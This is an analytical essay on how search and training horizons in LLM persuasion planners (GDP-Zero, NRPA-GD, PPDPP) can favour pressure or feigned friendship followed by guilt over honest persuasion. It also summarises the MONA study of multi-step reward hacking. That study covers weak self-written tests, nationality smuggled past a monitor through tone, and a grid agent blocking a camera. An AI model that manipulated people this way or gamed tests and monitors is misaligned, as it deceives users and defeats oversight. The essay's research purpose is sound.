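A planner that looks one turn ahead chooses pressure because its search covers only the immediate drawbacks of building rapport. A three-turn search also covers the later benefits, so the planner builds rapport. With five turns, feigned friendship scores even higher. That false friendship ends in a guilt trip, so the longest and shortest horizons both lead to coercion.

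If the numbers instead made honest persuasion both the slowest plan and the most successful, extending the horizon would only make coercion less attractive. Whether honest persuasion has both properties depends on how people respond to each plan, but the planner's estimates come only from simulated users.

The example also assumes that a refusal ends the conversation. In PPDPP, a conversation continues until it reaches the goal or the eighth turn, so the planner can try again after a refusal. If pressure had a 0.4 chance of success every time, applying it on all eight turns would be worth 0.84. Trying honest rapport, and trying it once more if it failed, would be worth only 0.62. Pressure would then be the best plan at every horizon from one turn to eight.

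Real people may get angry or leave after one or two attempts to pressure them. If a simulated person always stays and is as likely to give in on the eighth attempt as on the first, repeated pressure will look much more effective than it is with real people. A longer horizon makes this worse by giving the planner more attempts.

### How turn costs favour pressure

Designers often add a penalty for each turn to discourage needlessly long conversations, which is the reason Deng and colleagues give for theirs. But this also penalises honest persuasion that takes time. The next table uses the original example, in which a refusal ends the conversation, with a horizon long enough to include all three plans.

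| Cost per unfinished turn | Pressure | Honest rapport | Feigned friendship, then guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.95** |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| 0.14 | 0.40 | **0.42** | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Honest rapport scores highest only when the penalty per turn is between 0.125 and 0.15. Below that range, the planner chooses the long deception, and above it, immediate pressure. A designer who raised the penalty to stop the feigned friendship could easily end up with immediate pressure instead.

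Discounting has a similar effect. With no turn cost, pressure is best if the discount factor γ is below about 0.76, honest rapport if it is between 0.76 and 0.86, and feigned friendship above that.

NRPA-GD could choose pressure over the slow deception, even though it simulates whole conversations and its penalty for each extra turn is only 0.001. It keeps only its best-scoring conversation, and a success on turn 1 scores higher than any later success. If the search tried pressure ten times, there would be a 99% chance of at least one success on turn 1.

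### Consequences after someone agrees

A longer tree or rollout can't take account of regret if the reward stops when the person agrees. Suppose that each donation won by manipulation later costs the charity 0.5, through complaints, cancelled pledges or donors who never give again. The expected values with a turn cost of 0.1 become:

| Plan | Value before the later cost | Value after it |
|---|---|---|
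| Pressure | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Honest rapport | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| Feigned friendship, then guilt | 0.55 | 0.075 |

Honest rapport is again the best plan. A much smaller later penalty would be enough here, since any penalty above about 0.053 makes feigned friendship worth less than rapport. To account for this penalty, the planner would still need real follow-up data or a simulator that predicts regret correctly.

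GDP-Zero, NRPA-GD and PPDPP all leave out consequences that appear after the conversation ends. In emotional support, PPDPP's judge assesses the patient during the conversation, so a false reassurance isn't penalized if the patient discovers a week later that it was false. In bargaining, the reward doesn't include the chance that a seller discovers the buyer's lie and refuses to deal with them again.

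Moving the cutoff later can also make manipulation more attractive. If the reward counted future donations and the person never discovered that the friendship was false, the deception could keep raising the planner's score. The extra time helps only when manipulation eventually lowers that score.

### The timing of GDP-Zero's requests

GDP-Zero's conversations with people offer some evidence about whether search makes a planner more patient. Yu and colleagues compared the dialogue acts it chose with those chosen by ChatGPT without search. Both most often chose greetings in turns 1 and 2, logical appeals in turns 3 to 5 and emotional appeals in turns 6 to 10. In turns 3 to 5, however, ChatGPT strongly preferred logical appeals, while GDP-Zero used logical, emotional and credibility appeals about equally.

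GDP-Zero requested a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in the next five. Yu and colleagues call this a more "conservative" strategy, in which the system builds up arguments before making a request that might fail if made too early. In one of their examples, GDP-Zero didn't increase the person's intention to donate, but it avoided a premature request.

We would expect this pattern if simulating the future makes a planner more patient. A patient planner isn't necessarily honest, since one that feigned friendship would also delay its request. But GDP-Zero was rated less manipulative, which is evidence against feigned friendship.

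The planner's later requests may also have little to do with how far ahead it searches. GDP-Zero ends every evaluation by asking the simulated persuadee for a donation, whatever act the planner chose. Choosing a request therefore produces two requests in a row, whereas choosing a logical appeal puts an argument before the request. Since the planner gains little by choosing a request itself, even a search that looked only one act ahead might delay requests.

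Unlike ChatGPT without search, GDP-Zero also tries less likely acts and selects the best wording, and either could change the order of the conversation. Yu and colleagues' tests of longer searches don't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, because extra iterations deepen the search but also evaluate each act more times. Those tests compared single replies, so they couldn't show when in a conversation the planner would ask for money.

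### More empathy and worse prices

Wang and colleagues describe the second level of NRPA-GD as a deeper search. In their human evaluation of 50 emotional support conversations, level 1 tended to give concrete suggestions, while level 2 focused more on empathy. Both identified the patient's problem about equally well. In bargaining, annotators considered level 1 more reasonable and level 2 more effective at reaching a deal.

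Both levels simulate conversations to the end, with the same limit of ten turns. "Deeper" refers to the nesting of the algorithm, not to a longer view of the conversation. The more empathetic level 2 even finished slightly sooner in the main tests. These results therefore don't show that looking further ahead makes a planner kinder to patients or more willing to compromise with sellers.

The bargaining result also depends on the language model:

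| Backbone model | Sale-to-list ratio, level 1 | Sale-to-list ratio, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.637 | 0.516 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.517 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.616 | 0.631 |

Of the four models, only ChatGPT showed a large fall in the ratio. Even if all four had, a lower ratio would mean only that the buyer paid more. It would not show whether the buyer applied pressure, because a buyer can do so and still get a poor price, or get a good price with honest arguments.

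### Turn-by-turn advice and whole-conversation training

PPDPP's results allow another rough comparison. A rival method, Ask-an-Expert, uses a language model's expert advice for the next reply. Deng and colleagues say this kind of method ignores the long-term goal. Ask-an-Expert did relatively well in the first few turns but quickly lost its advantage as conversations went on, which suggests that planning for later turns helps.

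The human evaluation of emotional support doesn't match the pattern in NRPA-GD. Annotators found Ask-an-Expert, which plans one reply at a time, more comforting than PPDPP in 27% of comparisons and less comforting in 14%. PPDPP, whose planner was trained on whole conversations, gave more helpful suggestions in 52% and less helpful ones in 12%. The two systems differ in far more than their horizons, so this doesn't show that a long horizon reduces empathy, but it weakens the case that a long horizon generally increases it.

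Reinforcement learning didn't make PPDPP's conversations longer overall either. Compared with imitation alone, it shortened emotional support conversations from 5.24 turns to 4.56 and tutoring from 3.41 to 3.03. Negotiations stayed about the same length (5.57 turns before, 5.62 after). A planner trained with a penalty for every turn that leaves the conversation unfinished can learn from distant results and still tend to finish quickly.

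Researchers could isolate the effect of the horizon by training several copies of PPDPP that differ only in how many future turns count towards the return, such as one, three and eight. For GDP-Zero, they could limit the search tree to different depths while giving each opening dialogue act the same number of evaluations. Both tests should use simulated people who can leave the conversation, and reviewers should check the messages for coercion.

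### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The closest experimental evidence on horizons comes from outside persuasion. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focused on multi-step hacks, where an early action looks harmless but sets up a later one. Feigning friendship and then using guilt to persuade someone has the same structure.

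Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces those future rewards with an overseer's judgment. It chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may be a person, a written rule or another AI model, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the action. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

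Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The MONA version earned lower rewards but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, which may have affected what it learned.

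The same type of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and those of an otherwise identical English applicant more negatively. The MONA version's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

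Farquhar and colleagues directly varied how many steps ahead an agent optimised in a simple grid game. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. When approval was accurate, an agent that optimised one step ahead behaved as intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, agents with very short horizons failed at the task. Even when approval was very noisy, agents with some intermediate horizon still did well without blocking the camera.

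In the grid game, as in the persuasion example, an intermediate horizon gave the honest result. The game supports the point that a longer horizon can reveal a profitable hack, but it can't show how often this happens in conversation, where the hack would have to work on a person.

### Using approval in persuasion

In the first turn of the persuasion example, pressure has an immediate value of 0.40. Suppose a reviewer gives it no approval for the future, so its total stays at 0.40. An honest opening has an immediate value of −0.10, but the reviewer estimates that it will bring 0.60 later, for a total of 0.50. A false claim of friendship also has an immediate value of −0.10. If the reviewer recognises the lie and gives it no approval, its total stays at −0.10. If the reviewer believes the lie, its total is 0.50, the same as the honest opening. Even then, training doesn't favour the lie over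 the honest opening, because the success of the later guilt trip doesn't count towards the first turn.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The guilt trip could also need only one step, because once someone trusts the planner, a single message that makes them feel guilty might win an immediate donation. The reviewer would have to recognise the guilt trip and disapprove strongly enough to outweigh the donation. The method also assumes that each step is small enough to judge, but one long message could contain both the false friendship and the guilt trip.

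The source of the approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. A dialogue planner could have the same problem if approval depended on whether a simulated person eventually donates. GDP-Zero's leaf value has a similar weakness because it depends on a simulated reaction. Under MONA, a reviewer would judge whether the message seems like a good step in an honest appeal, without seeing whether it worked.

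Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary training that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and then adds approval. This limits distant rewards more firmly than discounting does. With γ at 0.8 and no turn cost, honest rapport is worth 0.45 and feigned friendship 0.39. If the guilt trip brought in a donation three times as large, feigned friendship would be worth 1.17, more than honest rapport. Under a three-turn limit, the larger donation wouldn't count on the first turn. Later rewards can still have some indirect influence, because they affect what the agent learns to do on later turns, which affects the rewards within the limit.

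MONA's main drawback is that it can also rule out good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the game and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In persuasion, a reviewer might reject an unusual question that would have helped someone decide, and the planner would never learn to ask it. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of the systems available in 2025 to try better monitoring first, because MONA's benefits were likely to matter more for systems whose plans people can't reliably judge.
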